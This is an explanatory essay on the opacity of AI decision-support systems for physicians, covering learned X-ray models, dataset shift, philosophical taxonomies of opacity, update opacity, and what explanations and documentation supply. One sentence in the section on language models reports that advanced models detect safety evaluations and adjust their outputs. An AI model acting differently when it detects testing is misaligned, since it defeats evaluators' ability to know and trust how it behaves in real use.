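# Opacity of AI in decision support: what explanations and documentation do for expert users

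## Decision support and the experts who rely on it

A decision support system is software that gives advice on a case to a person who makes the decision and is responsible for it. The advice can be a warning that two drugs interact, a probability that a patient will develop sepsis, an outline around a suspicious spot on a scan, or a written answer to a question. Physicians are the best-studied users, but judges, social workers and loan officers work with such systems too. Many newer systems run on AI models whose workings their users cannot follow and whose training data they have never seen. This problem is usually called opacity, which means a given person's inability to know the facts about a system that are relevant to their use of it. Researchers and regulators have proposed two main remedies, explanations and documentation. An explanation is a statement or display, shown with an output,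 of why the model produced it. Documentation is a written record of a model's training data, intended use, testing and limits.

In the United States, whether a professional can check the basis for software's advice also affects whether the software is regulated as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some decision support software from the legal category of medical devices, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates such devices, interprets the exemption. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary, one criterion is that the software must let the professional "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that the professional does not rely primarily on it. Software that analyses medical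 images does not qualify for the exemption.

### From written rules to learned models

Early systems were less opaque because people had written down everything in them. In the early 1970s, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, a program that identified the bacteria behind severe infections and recommended antibiotics. It held about 600 rules drawn from experts. One rule was roughly that if the culture came from blood, the organism is gram-negative and rod-shaped, and the patient has serious burns, then there is weak evidence (0.4 on a scale where 1 is certainty) that the organism is *Pseudomonas*. A physician could ask how the program had reached a conclusion and see the rules it had applied. Specialists rated 65% of its prescriptions acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five Stanford faculty members. Hospitals never used it routinely, mostly because a physician had to type every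 fact about the patient into a stand-alone machine.

Most clinical systems are still rule-based, according to *Computerized decision support for antimicrobial prescribing* (2025). Clinicians and developers write the rules together, evaluate them and then validate them in clinical settings. *Large language models and conditional rules in clinical decision support systems* (2026) describes this cycle as a heavy demand on clinicians' time. The rules work well for checking allergies and drug interactions, but *The Infectious Diseases Orchestrator* (2025) notes that they work poorly for decisions that depend on context. Nobody has managed to write rules that interpret an X-ray the way a radiologist does.

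Learned models fill that gap. Developers give a computer many past cases with their answers and let it find the pattern. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,430 FDA authorisations of these devices through 2025. The agency granted about two a year until 2015 and 331 in 2025. Radiology accounted for 77.5% of authorisations from 2023 to 2025. But authorisation doesn't mean that physicians use a device. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,692 physicians, and only 17% of those who answered the question had AI help with diagnosis in their practice. A larger share, 39%, used AI to summarise research and standards of care.

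Language models account for most of that second use. They learn from very large bodies of text to continue a passage, so they can answer a question in prose. Monthly users of OpenEvidence, one such tool for clinicians, rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. About half of the queries concerned clinical decisions, and 13.9% concerned diagnosis. Clinicians often asked about topics outside their specialty, where they are less able to notice a wrong answer.

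### How a learned model is made

Suppose an emergency physician orders a chest X-ray for a patient with a cough and a mild fever. The hospital's software displays "pneumonia, 0.82" beside the image. The company that sold the hospital this software trained its model on X-rays from two other hospitals.

The case is invented, but Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) report a close counterpart in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They trained models on X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, then tested them on X-rays from a third source in Indiana. Their procedure shows where a number like 0.82 comes from.

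Training the model begins with labelled cases, here X-rays marked for whether pneumonia is present. Such labels seldom come from a fresh look at every image. For Mount Sinai, the team hand-labelled 405 radiologists' reports, trained a text-processing program on them, and used it to label the remaining X-rays from their reports. An X-ray counted as positive if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia even as a possibility. The model therefore learned to predict what radiologists had written rather than whether the patient turned out to have pneumonia.

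The team then split the patients at the two training sites, using images from 70% for training and 10% to decide when to stop training, and holding out the other 20% for the final test.

The model itself is a very long formula that turns the pixels of an image into a number. Its parameters are the adjustable quantities in that formula, and this one had 6,963,081 of them. The last step of such a formula squeezes a running total *z* into the range from 0 to 1:

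*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

A total of about 1.52 gives a score of 0.82. During training, the computer compares each score *p* with the label and calculates a penalty of −ln(*p*) if the label is "pneumonia" and −ln(1 − *p*) if it is not. A score of 0.82 gets a penalty of 0.20 if the label is "pneumonia" and 1.71 if it is not, so confident mistakes get a much larger penalty. The computer then shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this over the whole collection until the scores on the set-aside 10% stop improving. Nobody chooses what any single parameter stands for. When a new patient's X-ray arrives, the software runs the finished formula on it once and displays the result.

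### Testing a model, at home and elsewhere

Someone has to pick a threshold to turn a model's score into a yes or no. Sensitivity is the share of cases with the condition that the model flags, and specificity is the share of cases without it that the model does not flag. A 2026 trial protocol, *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings*, gives a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70 for consolidation, the filling of air spaces in the lung that is typical of pneumonia. At those values, the model would correctly flag 95 of 100 patients with consolidation and wrongly flag 30 of 100 without it. Lowering the threshold catches more true cases but also raises more false alarms. Researchers often summarise performance across all thresholds with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly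 chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 is perfect.

These figures describe the cases in the test. Dataset shift is a difference between the cases used to train a model and the cases it is now used on, such as older patients, another make of scanner or a rarer disease. External validation tests a model on cases from places or periods not included in its training data. *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers* (2024) points out that developers often skip this step and test on part of the same sample they used for training, which cannot reveal a shift.

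The error can be large. The model that Zech and colleagues trained on both hospitals reached an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.815 in Indiana. Much of the higher score came from differences between the hospitals rather than signs of disease in the lungs. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health, so a rule that ignored the image and ranked patients by hospital alone scored 0.861. A model could also tell the hospitals apart almost perfectly from the image, in part by a metal marker that technicians place in the corner. To check that the difference in pneumonia rates was the cause, Zech and colleagues built a training set in which both hospitals had the same rate. The scores fell to 0.739 at the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana, which nearly closed the gap.

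Later work found mixed results. In *An ensemble model approach for identifying pulmonary tuberculosis on chest X-ray* (2026), every individual model was nearly perfect on internal tests but did worse on outside images, and two were unusable on them. But *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2025), a systematic review of six models, includes several that performed nearly as well on outside data. The AUC fell from 0.91 to 0.90 for a chest CT model and from 0.95 to 0.91 for a prostate MRI model. A physician cannot assume that a model will work or fail in a new hospital until somebody has tested it there.

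### Developer, hospital, expert user and patient

Four parties are involved with the score of 0.82, and they know different things. The developer has the test results, the history of changes to the model, and the training images (or at least once had them), but does not see the patient.

The hospital chooses and pays for the system, and it is often the only party that could test the model on local cases. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, a brief based on a national survey, found that 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI within their electronic record systems in 2024. Of these hospitals, 80% used models from their record system's vendor. Among those using predictive AI, 82% reported evaluating models for accuracy and 74% for bias, but fewer had evaluated all or most of their models (71% for accuracy and 57% for bias). The hospitals reported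 these figures themselves, and the figures don't show how thorough the checks were or whether the results reached staff on the wards.

An expert user, such as a physician, is trained in the field of the decision but usually not in machine learning. Unlike the developer, a physician can examine the patient, read the X-ray and recall similar cases. Physicians know less about the software. In the American Medical Association survey, 27% of physicians had received no training in AI from any source, and only 11% of those with some training had received a lot. Nine percent were unsure which AI tools their practice offered.

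The patient lives with the outcome but will usually see neither the score nor any documentation about the model. The patient can reasonably expect the physician to use the advice well, which requires more than trusting it.

Over-reliance means following wrong advice, as when the patient with the cough has heart failure and the physician prescribes antibiotics because of the score of 0.82. Under-reliance means rejecting correct advice, as when the patient does have pneumonia and the physician dismisses the score and sends the patient home. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A physician who accepts every output never under-relies on the model, but is only as accurate as the model.

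Access to good advice does not guarantee better decisions. In *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a review of 45 studies, Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2025) cite an experiment in which a chatbot outperformed physicians on a diagnostic reasoning task, but physicians with access to the chatbot did no better than those without it. The wider evidence looks more favourable, with Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) finding results in a positive direction in 121 of 140 studies in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*. They warn against reading this as a success rate because the studies defined success in very different ways, including as user acceptance, and usually measured short-term task performance. Of the 26 studies on treatment decisions and planning, four examined patient outcomes.

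### What the physician may not know

Back in the emergency department, the physician has to decide how much weight to give the number on the screen. Several facts that might help are missing:

- Why this image scored high. The model may have responded to a shadow in the lower lung, or to a marker in the corner of the film.
- What 0.82 means. It looks like an 82% chance of pneumonia, but that reading holds only if about 82 of every 100 patients with this score have the disease. At a hospital where pneumonia is much rarer than in the training data, the true share could be far lower. In Indiana, where 1% of the images showed pneumonia, only about one in 77 of the X-rays that the Zech model flagged was a true case.
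- Whose images and labels trained the model. The two hospitals may have treated older or sicker patients, and "pneumonia" may have meant a confirmed diagnosis or a passing mention in a report.
- How well the model performs here. The vendor's brochure may give a sensitivity and a specificity, but from other hospitals.
- Whether it has changed since last year. The vendor may have issued a new version. The hospital may equally have bought new scanners, in which case the same model is now reading different pictures.

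The vendor has some of these facts on file. Others would take a local study to find out, and even the engineers who built the model may not be able to explain the first of them. The physician may not need all of them to treat this patient well. The first question is therefore which missing facts matter for the decision, and the second is whether explanations and documentation supply them. The third is how an explanation meant to help can lead a competent physician to dismiss a sound score or believe a false one.

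## Kinds of opacity

The emergency physician lacks facts about the score of 0.82 for different reasons. Philosophers and computer scientists have sorted these reasons in several ways, often using different names for the same kind of opacity or the same name for different kinds. Sorting them is useful in practice because a remedy for one kind may have no effect on another.

### Opaque to whom?

Most of this literature starts from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who was writing about computer simulations in science. Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, called a process epistemically opaque to a person X at a time *t* if X's knowledge at that moment leaves out any of its "epistemically relevant elements" ("epistemic" means having to do with knowledge). Write *R* for the set of relevant elements and *K*(X, *t*) for the elements that X knows at that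 time. The process is opaque to X at *t* whenever

*R* ⊄ *K*(X, *t*)

that is, whenever *R* contains at least one element that X does not know. On this definition no system is simply opaque. It is opaque to somebody at some moment. The origin of the training X-rays may be opaque to the physician today and familiar to the vendor's engineer, and a one-page summary could change the physician's position tomorrow.

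Humphreys added a stronger notion, in which a process is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all the relevant elements. He thought most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to humans, since no person or group could follow so many steps.

The weak point in Humphreys's definition is the word "relevant", whose meaning he left to depend on the kind of process. *Opacity thought through* (Beisbart 2021) illustrates the problem with a climate simulation, but it also applies to the X-ray model. If we divide the model's calculation coarsely (an image goes in, a formula runs, a score comes out), every element is relevant, but the physician knows them all and nothing is opaque. If we divide it into millions of multiplications, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that any single one is relevant. In 2018, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek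 proposed repairing the definition by calling a process opaque to people who cannot survey all the steps of its justification. Beisbart takes this to mean that a computation is opaque if nobody can check its correctness by hand. This test is clear, but a physician could be certain that the computer calculated correctly and still not know whether to give the score any weight. Beisbart prefers to treat opacity as a matter of degree, so that a method is opaque to the extent that people find it hard to know and understand why its results arise.

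For an expert user, the purpose determines what is relevant. Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, illustrate this with the question "Why is that car red?" In a physics lesson, a good answer mentions wavelengths of light. At a dealership, a good answer may be that no other colour was in stock. Both answers are true, but neither would be useful in the other setting. Beisbart worries that tying relevance to people's projects makes opacity arbitrary, since a process would stop being opaque to anyone who lost interest in it. This worry is weaker in medicine, where the task determines what is relevant, regardless of the physician's interests. If the patient is a child and the developer tested the model only on adults, that fact is relevant to the decision even if the physician never asks about it.

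Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, also objects that accounts following Humphreys tend to attribute opacity to the limitations of the person, when some opacity has other sources. This point is compatible with a relative definition. If a developer deletes the record of the order in which the computer processed the training images, no amount of skill will recover that order. The process is then opaque to everyone because the record is missing.

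### Secrecy, skill and scale

Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) gives the best-known division, which sorts opacity by cause. Companies and states may conceal how a system works. People may lack the technical training to understand it. Opacity may also come from machine learning itself at the scale where it is useful, because a model with millions of parameters does not reach a result the way people reason. All three can affect the same physician. The vendor treats the model as a trade secret, the physician could not read the code, and a specialist who could read it would still not find the reason for an output of 0.82.

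Burrell argued that choosing a remedy depends on telling these forms apart. Disclosure rules address secrecy and education addresses illiteracy, but neither enables a person to follow how a model with seven million parameters reaches its output. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* criticizes Burrell for not defining opacity itself, and describes the form that comes from machine learning as a variant of Humphreys' notion. Later authors have made finer divisions for the same reason as Burrell. In *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems*, Mann, Crook and colleagues (2023) list eight sources in three groups (architectural, analytical and socio-technical) and argue that the best way to make a system transparent depends on the source.

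Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, instead distinguishes kinds of opacity by who lacks an answer and whether anyone could find it. Opacity is "shallow" when the person affected does not know how a system reached its output but the institution running it could find out, as when a bank refuses someone a credit card and says only that "the system has decided". In "standard" or black-box opacity, the experts don't know either. "Deep" opacity concerns questions that no expert could settle even with the best efforts. Müller's main example is whether a set of personal data is truly anonymous. Nobody can guarantee that it is, because a future method, or a second set of data combined with the first, might reveal who the people are. This matters to the patients whose X-rays trained the model, but has no bearing on whether the patient with the cough has pneumonia.

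Shallow opacity overlaps heavily with Burrell's category of secrecy, and it is the easiest kind to remove. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that when the barrier is a company's choice, ordinary legal reform such as mandatory disclosure or access for auditors can remove it.

### Inference and training

Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, divides black-box opacity into two parts. A deep neural network, such as the X-ray model, passes its input through many layers of simple calculations. It has inference opacity when even experts cannot, on inspection, say why in general it produces a given output from a given input. It has training opacity when experts cannot say how the training data produced its parameters. Søgaard compares these with two reasons a doctor might give for diagnosing cancer. The doctor might refer to the case at hand, by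 pointing to a patch on the scan that looks like a tumour, or to past cases, by saying that the patient's symptoms match those of earlier patients who had cancer.

Søgaard looks for the source of each kind of opacity by taking a model that everybody considers transparent, such as a small decision tree (a flowchart of yes-or-no questions), and adding one property of neural networks at a time. If the model becomes opaque, that property is enough to cause opacity. Several properties that researchers often blame are not enough. One is nonlinearity, meaning that equal changes in the input do not always produce equal changes in the output. Small decision trees are nonlinear, and people follow them as easily as they follow income tax bands. Internal quantities with no obvious real-world meaning also do not make a model opaque when there are only a few of them.

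Size is enough to cause inference opacity. Each branch of a decision tree may be easy to understand, but nobody can hold a million of them in mind. Søgaard notes that developers can sometimes remove 19 out of every 20 parameters from a network with little loss of performance. That would leave the X-ray model with about 348,000 of its 6,963,081 parameters, which is still too many to hold in mind.

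Training opacity arises instead because networks learn from small batches of cases in a random order, and the final parameters can depend heavily on that order. Even a network with two parameters would have this kind of opacity, although anyone could follow its calculation. A very large decision tree is hard to follow, but a specialist with the data can work out where any single branch came from.

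Søgaard also argues that the two are independent. Training usually begins from random parameter values, which could, by an extraordinary coincidence, match the final values of a network that had learned from thousands of X-rays. The two networks would then be equally hard to understand in use, though only one had been trained. So a full account of the training would not by itself explain the score of 0.82.

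Søgaard calls the claim that no small model has inference opacity a "bold empirical hypothesis", and does not prove that size is the only cause of inference opacity. The cutoff for "small" is also unclear. A physician who can follow a ten-question decision tree at a desk may find it too long during a resuscitation, which is another reason to keep defining opacity relative to a person and a time, as Humphreys does.

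### Access, meaning and the link to disease

In *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, Facchini and Termine sort opacity by what a person is trying to learn. They object that computer scientists tend to treat it as a fixed property of certain models. Neuroscientists who study vision can regard a deep network as more transparent than a set of written rules, because its layers resemble the processing they want to understand. A molecular biologist trying to learn how a mutation causes disease may find a deep network and a simple decision tree equally opaque, because neither reveals the mechanism.

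Their "access opacity" concerns the system itself: the training data, the learning procedure and the finished model. A person may lack access to these because of secrecy, lack of background knowledge or complexity, so the term covers all of Burrell's forms. Here the term covers only facts that exist and that the user could understand but has not been given. This narrower sense is more useful for choosing a remedy because giving the user the facts is then enough.

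"Semantic opacity" concerns what the parts of a system mean. A rule in MYCIN, the early program for choosing antibiotics, contained terms such as bacteria and burns, but a parameter in a neural network need not stand for anything a physician would recognise. Facchini and Termine distinguish opacity of content, where people cannot tell what the stored information means, from opacity of inference, where they cannot make sense of the steps that use it.

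"Link opacity" concerns the relation between a model and the thing it describes. Facchini and Termine define it for scientific research, where a model may predict a phenomenon well without revealing its causes, mechanisms or laws. The metal marker in the corner of the X-ray is a medical example. Seeing the marker helps predict pneumonia because it identifies the hospital, and so the likely rate of the disease. But this correlation isn't enough to determine what would happen if the technician removed the marker. The score might fall, but the patient's lungs would be the same. Even a physician who knew exactly which pixels raised the score would need medical knowledge to judge whether those pixels had anything to do with disease.

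Kathleen Creel (2020) divides transparency according to the layers of a computer system. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm as a whole, structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries it out, and run transparency is knowledge of what happened on a particular occasion, with a particular machine and data. Søgaard places both inference and training opacity at the level of the algorithm, but the run can matter a great deal in a hospital. If the image archive blurred fine detail by compressing X-rays before sending them to the model, the score could be wrong for a reason that nobody in the emergency department could see, even if the algorithm and code were public and flawless.

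### Update opacity

These divisions all describe a system at one moment. But developers also retrain models, often to correct for dataset shift, so a physician who has learned when to trust a system may be relying on experience with a version that has since been replaced. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, calls the resulting problem update opacity. It occurs when experts cannot tell, on inspection, why the current version of a model gives a different output from an earlier version for the same input.

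In Hatherley's example, two patients are alike in every relevant respect. A doctor enters the first patient's details, accepts the system's diagnosis and treats the patient. The developer then updates the system, and when the doctor enters identical details for the second patient, the diagnosis is completely different. The newer version may be better overall but still wrong about this patient. A doctor who works at two hospitals can also get different answers for the same patient on the same day if each hospital updates its own copy of the system on local data.

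Hatherley cites experiments by Gagan Bansal and colleagues in which updates disrupted people's sense of when to rely on a system, and the joint performance of people and system dropped sharply. Performance recovered as people adjusted, but in a hospital, clinicians would be treating real patients while they adjusted.

The usual remedies do not address this well. An explanation of today's score describes today's model and contains nothing about last year's. A model card, a short document that reports how a model performed in tests, may go unrevised after an update, and overall figures for two versions won't tell a physician why one patient's result changed. Hatherley considers three alternatives:

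- A "bi-factual" explanation would compare two things that actually happened, and would say why the new version gave one diagnosis when the old version gave another. Like other explanations computed afterwards, it would only approximate what changed inside the model.
- An update card would list what changed in the training data, the test results and the known limits. It suits occasional updates. A developer who retrained a model every other day could hardly keep the cards current, and physicians would have little time to read them.
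- Developers could design updates to preserve the answers that users have learned to trust.

Bansal and colleagues supply a measure for the last approach, the compatibility score:

*C* = (cases that both versions get right) / (cases that the old version gets right)

Suppose the old X-ray model is right on 850 of 1,000 test images and the new one on 900. If both are right on 800, then *C* = 800/850, or about 0.94. The update corrects 100 old errors and introduces 50 new ones. The vendor can truthfully advertise a rise in accuracy from 85% to 90%, but physicians get 50 wrong answers in cases where they had learned from experience to expect right ones.

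The classification of update opacity is less settled. Hatherley first classed it as a subtype of inference opacity. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) instead treats it as access opacity, in Facchini and Termine's broad sense, extended over time. The paper describes three ways it can arise: nobody kept a usable record of the change, the record exists but the user cannot get it in time, or the user has the record but cannot use it. A clinician providing acute care may technically have access to release notes but have no realistic chance of reading them.

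Both classifications seem right about part of the problem. A vendor can disclose whether the model changed in March and how its test results changed, but it can't explain in a release note why this image now scores 0.82 instead of 0.40, because both scores come from opaque calculations.

Announcing every change would overwhelm users with notices, so Ferrario and Hatherley propose that developers tell users about a change only when it is large enough to affect how they should rely on the system. The EU's AI Act sets a coarser threshold for deciding when a high-risk system needs a fresh assessment. It requires one after a "substantial modification", roughly an unforeseen change that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Ferrario and Hatherley argue that under these rules a retrained model can stay within the limits of its original assessment and still behave differently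 enough that a physician ought to know. In the United States, the FDA lets developers specify planned changes in advance, along with the methods for making them safely.

### One list for an expert user

Many of these terms overlap. Burrell's secrecy, Müller's shallow opacity and one part of Facchini and Termine's access opacity describe the same situation. For a physician, the semantic opacity of a network's parameters is part of not knowing why an image got its score. Link opacity divides into a question about the model (what feature of the image raised the score?) and a question for medicine (is that feature a sign of pneumonia?). The hospital or vendor could usually look up the details of a particular run. Müller's deep opacity mostly concerns privacy and can be left out.

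Often nobody has tested the model on patients like the one being treated. None of these divisions clearly covers this case, except where Ferrario and Hatherley mention missing records. The answer is unknown because the study hasn't been done, not because the vendor is hiding it or the mathematics obscures it. This situation needs its own entry because the remedy is to do the study.

| Kind | Question left open in the X-ray case | Who could answer it | Candidate remedy |
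|---|---|---|---|
| Access opacity | Whose X-rays trained the model, and how did the developer decide which showed pneumonia? | The developer | Documentation |
| Technical illiteracy | What does a sensitivity of 0.95 imply for this patient? | A colleague with statistical training | Education, clearer displays |
| Missing evidence | How often is the model right at this hospital? | Nobody yet; the hospital, after a local test | External validation |
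| Inference opacity | Why did this image score 0.82? | Nobody completely; specialists can approximate an answer | A post hoc explanation, or an inherently interpretable model in its place |
| Training opacity | How did the training X-rays lead to these parameters? | Nobody completely; the developer can retrain the model on altered data and compare | Training records and experiments |
| Update opacity | Would last year's version have given the same score, and if not, why? | The developer can rerun the old version, but may be unable to say why the scores differ | Update cards, compatible updates |

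Physicians will seldom need to resolve training opacity, since how each training image shifted the model's parameters mainly interests someone trying to repair the model. They may well want to know whether the training images included frail older patients, but that is a matter of access. It is an empirical question which of the other kinds of opacity trouble physicians most in practice.

### Four hard cases

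**A published score developed from unknown patients.** Imagine a risk score for pneumonia printed on a card: two points for fever, three for crackling sounds in the lungs, one for age over 65, and a table that converts the total into a probability. Any physician can calculate it by hand, so it has no inference opacity. But suppose nobody can say which patients' data were used to develop it.

The missing fact can change the answer greatly. Suppose four points on the score correspond to a 40% chance of pneumonia, and the score was developed in a hospital where 30% of the patients had the disease. The odds of pneumonia there were 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43, before anyone counted points, and 0.40/0.60, or about 0.67, for a patient with four points, so the four points multiplied the odds by about 1.56. In a clinic where only 3% of patients have pneumonia, the starting odds are about 0.031. Multiplying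 by 1.56 gives 0.048, a probability of about 4.6%. This assumes that the findings are equally informative in both places, which may also be false. A physician at the clinic who follows every step of the card's arithmetic could therefore overestimate the risk almost ninefold.

If the original records survive, this is access opacity, and adding a paragraph based on them can fix it. Otherwise, a new study is needed.

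**A deep network with open weights.** Suppose the X-ray developer publishes the code and all of the network's weights (its parameters). Reading one weight per second without sleep would take a person about 81 days and would not help them understand why the image scored 0.82. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) makes the general point that even experts who have the source code, the parameters and the training and test data find it difficult or impossible to see how these combine into a decision.

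Publishing the code alone achieves less. Code for training a network shows the procedure, so anyone can check it for mistakes. It doesn't include the trained parameters or the X-rays, which may still be secret, and the inference and training opacity remain.

Open weights let a hospital with the technical staff run the model on its own past cases without asking the vendor's permission. This does not reduce inference opacity, but it can supply the missing evidence about local performance, which may be more useful to the physician.

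**A secret decision tree.** Suppose the vendor's product is instead a decision tree with eight questions, which the company keeps as a trade secret. The physician sees only a score, just as with the deep network. But here the only obstacle is access opacity, which the vendor could remove by showing the path each patient takes through the tree. An approximate explanation would be unnecessary because the exact one would fit on a card. Disclosure would help much less if the tree had 100,000 branches, because the physician could see one patient's path but could not understand the whole tree well enough to predict its result for the next patient.

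The secret tree also shows why a physician cannot tell from the screen which kind of opacity is present. A vendor may say that its model is too complex to explain when it is actually withholding the explanation for commercial reasons, and only someone with access to the model can check.

**A language model that gives reasons.** Suppose the physician describes the patient to a language model, which suggests pneumonia. When the physician asks why, the model produces a clear paragraph about the fever, cough and crackles. That paragraph is a second output of the same kind of calculation that produced the diagnosis, and it does not necessarily describe how the model reached the diagnosis, even though it makes this system look like the most transparent of the four. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) classes all systems based on neural networks,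 including language models, as opaque both in practice and in principle. The Crooked Timber blog post *On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026) adds that neither users nor engineers can survey the steps behind an output in real time.

The paragraph can still be useful if the physician treats it as a medical argument. The physician can check whether the patient has crackles, and whether crackles suggest pneumonia, without knowing anything about the model. It would be a mistake to read the paragraph as a report of the model's inner workings, though fluent prose makes that mistake easy to make.

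Testing language models raises a further difficulty that testing the X-ray model does not. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, the most advanced models can detect safety evaluations with an accuracy approaching 80% and adjust their outputs in response. An evaluator may therefore be unable to determine how such a model will behave in real use, even with good test results, the weights and the training logs.

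### Matching information to need

Opacity depends on the person and the purpose, so its remedy does too. Discussions of informed consent to medical AI distinguish four levels of explicability, each corresponding to a different question.

*Disclosure* means saying whether anyone used an AI system at all. A patient needs to know this much to avoid being deceived. *Intelligibility* concerns how AI systems work in general: that they learn from past cases, produce scores and can fail on unfamiliar patients. It gives a patient or a newly trained physician a sense of the general risks. *Interpretability*, in this scheme, concerns one particular system. It covers where the training data came from, how experts labelled them, how the developer tested the model, how sensitive and specific it was, and who makes the final diagnosis. These facts let a physician identify risks for a particular patient or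 group. *Explainability* concerns a single output. A physician needs it to defend or challenge a decision, for instance when the model's score contradicts their own reading of the X-ray.

The word "interpretability" can mislead here, because computer scientists more often use it for models simple enough for a person to follow their calculations. A complete file on a deep network's data and testing would meet the consent scheme's definition, but the network's calculations would be as hard to follow as before. *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare* (Freyer, Groß and Lipprandt, 2024) makes a similar distinction in different terms. It uses "transparency" mostly for access to a system's attributes, such as its architecture, training data and performance, as distinct from the inner processes of the trained model. It also defines explainability as a relation in which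 somebody explains something to a particular recipient at a particular level of detail. An engineer's account of the network's layers could therefore explain the system very well to another engineer without explaining it to the physician.

The four levels concern separate questions, and the top level does not include the others. A perfect explanation of the 0.82 would not show whether the developer had ever tested the model on patients over 80. Nor would a thorough test report show whether a metal marker had raised this patient's score. Documentation mainly addresses opacity at the level of the particular system, while explanations address it at the level of the single output.

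Besold and Uckelman offer a way to judge whether information suits its recipient. They count a reason as a practical explanation if it is relevant to the purpose of the question, lets the hearer act in a more informed way, and is at least approximately true. Suppose the physician's main concern is whether the model misses pneumonia in frail patients without a fever. An accurate heat map over the lower lung could fail to address that concern, but a table of the model's sensitivity in such patients would address it.

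## What experts want to know, and how they cope without it

Most research on what expert users want to know consists of interviews, often with a real or mock system on the screen. A few researchers have instead spent months watching experts work with systems that give no reasons for their output.

### What French specialists asked about

Legal writing on AI in Europe concentrates on whether people can get an explanation of an algorithm's logic, and some of it questions whether systems too opaque to provide one should be legal. In *The black box and the physician*, Desmoulin (2024) examined whether medical professionals share this concern. Between March 2022 and March 2024, a team held 15 non-directive interviews with people working in cancer care in Lille, Lyon, Paris and Toulouse, including radiologists, pathologists, oncologists and computing specialists. They talked for one to three hours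 about their careers and tools, and the interviewers did not steer them towards transparency. Seven neurologists also filled in a 52-question evaluation form after spending a few hours with a multiple sclerosis prototype that shows how similar patients fared on different treatments.

A radiologist in Lille brought up opacity without prompting when comparing two programs for reading mammograms. One was "very, very opaque", partly because the manufacturer protected it as industrial property. The makers of the other had explained from the start that a figure of 63% beside a circled area meant that 63% of such images in their database had been cancer. With this explanation, a user knows what the figure means, though not how the program calculates it. The meaning of the 0.82 score was one of the facts that the emergency physician lacked.

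The participants described ways to limit the effects of opacity, and did not conclude that hospitals should refuse opaque systems. Desmoulin groups these ways into five categories, ranging from the design of a system to its use.

Only some of the experts were interested in choosing the algorithm. Two people who had worked on the same program for outlining organs on scans differed in this. An oncologist left machine learning to the data scientists ("That's not my field at all"), while a researcher in physical activity discussed the possible algorithms with them.

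All the doctors cared about the data. One neurologist pointed out that grouping treatments by class of drug, instead of by individual drug, gives more patients to compare. The neurologists said they would not use the tool while part of its database was inaccessible. Others worried about data quality because they had done the labelling themselves. A pathologist in Toulouse called the work "thankless" and said the people doing it were quite often unsure of their own labels.

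Some teams also paired an opaque model with a method that people could follow. One project used a machine-learning model to identify, from tissue slides, the organ where a spreading cancer began. The team planned to couple it to an expert system (a program of written rules) containing the literature on tissue staining. Physicians would have more reason to accept a result on which the two agree, and any disagreement may help locate the error. Legal writers more often treat explainable models as a replacement for opaque ones.

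Validation was the other major concern besides data. An oncologist in Lyon recalled inviting IBM to present Watson for Oncology, a system that suggested cancer treatments, and trying it on about five cases in front of specialists. The specialists could tell that three of the suggestions were wrong. The neurologists trusted the multiple sclerosis tool partly because it agreed with published results and expert centres had validated it.

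The last of the five ways is to inform users. The same oncologist feared that physicians would use models on patients unlike those in the training data. The oncologist said physicians would need to know which patients had supplied that data, just as "today they know the inclusion criteria for therapeutic trials". Inclusion criteria are the rules for who may enter a trial, such as an age range or a stage of disease. A physician who reads that a drug trial enrolled only adults under 70 knows to be careful with a patient of 85, even without fully understanding how the drug works. The oncologist's complaint concerns access opacity, as described earlier, and the developer could resolve it with a page of text.

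The participants' idea of an explanation differed from the lawyers'. The neurologists all favoured the "Explanation of Results" section of the multiple sclerosis prototype. It describes the databases and shows the sources and results in different ways, but it doesn't describe how the algorithm works.

An important limit of the study, which Desmoulin states, is that every participant worked on developing medical AI. A pathologist who has spent weeks labelling slides has good reason to worry about the labels, but a physician who sees only the score may never think of them. The sample is also small, and Desmoulin warns against concluding from it that explanation matters little to physicians.

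### Getting to know a new colleague

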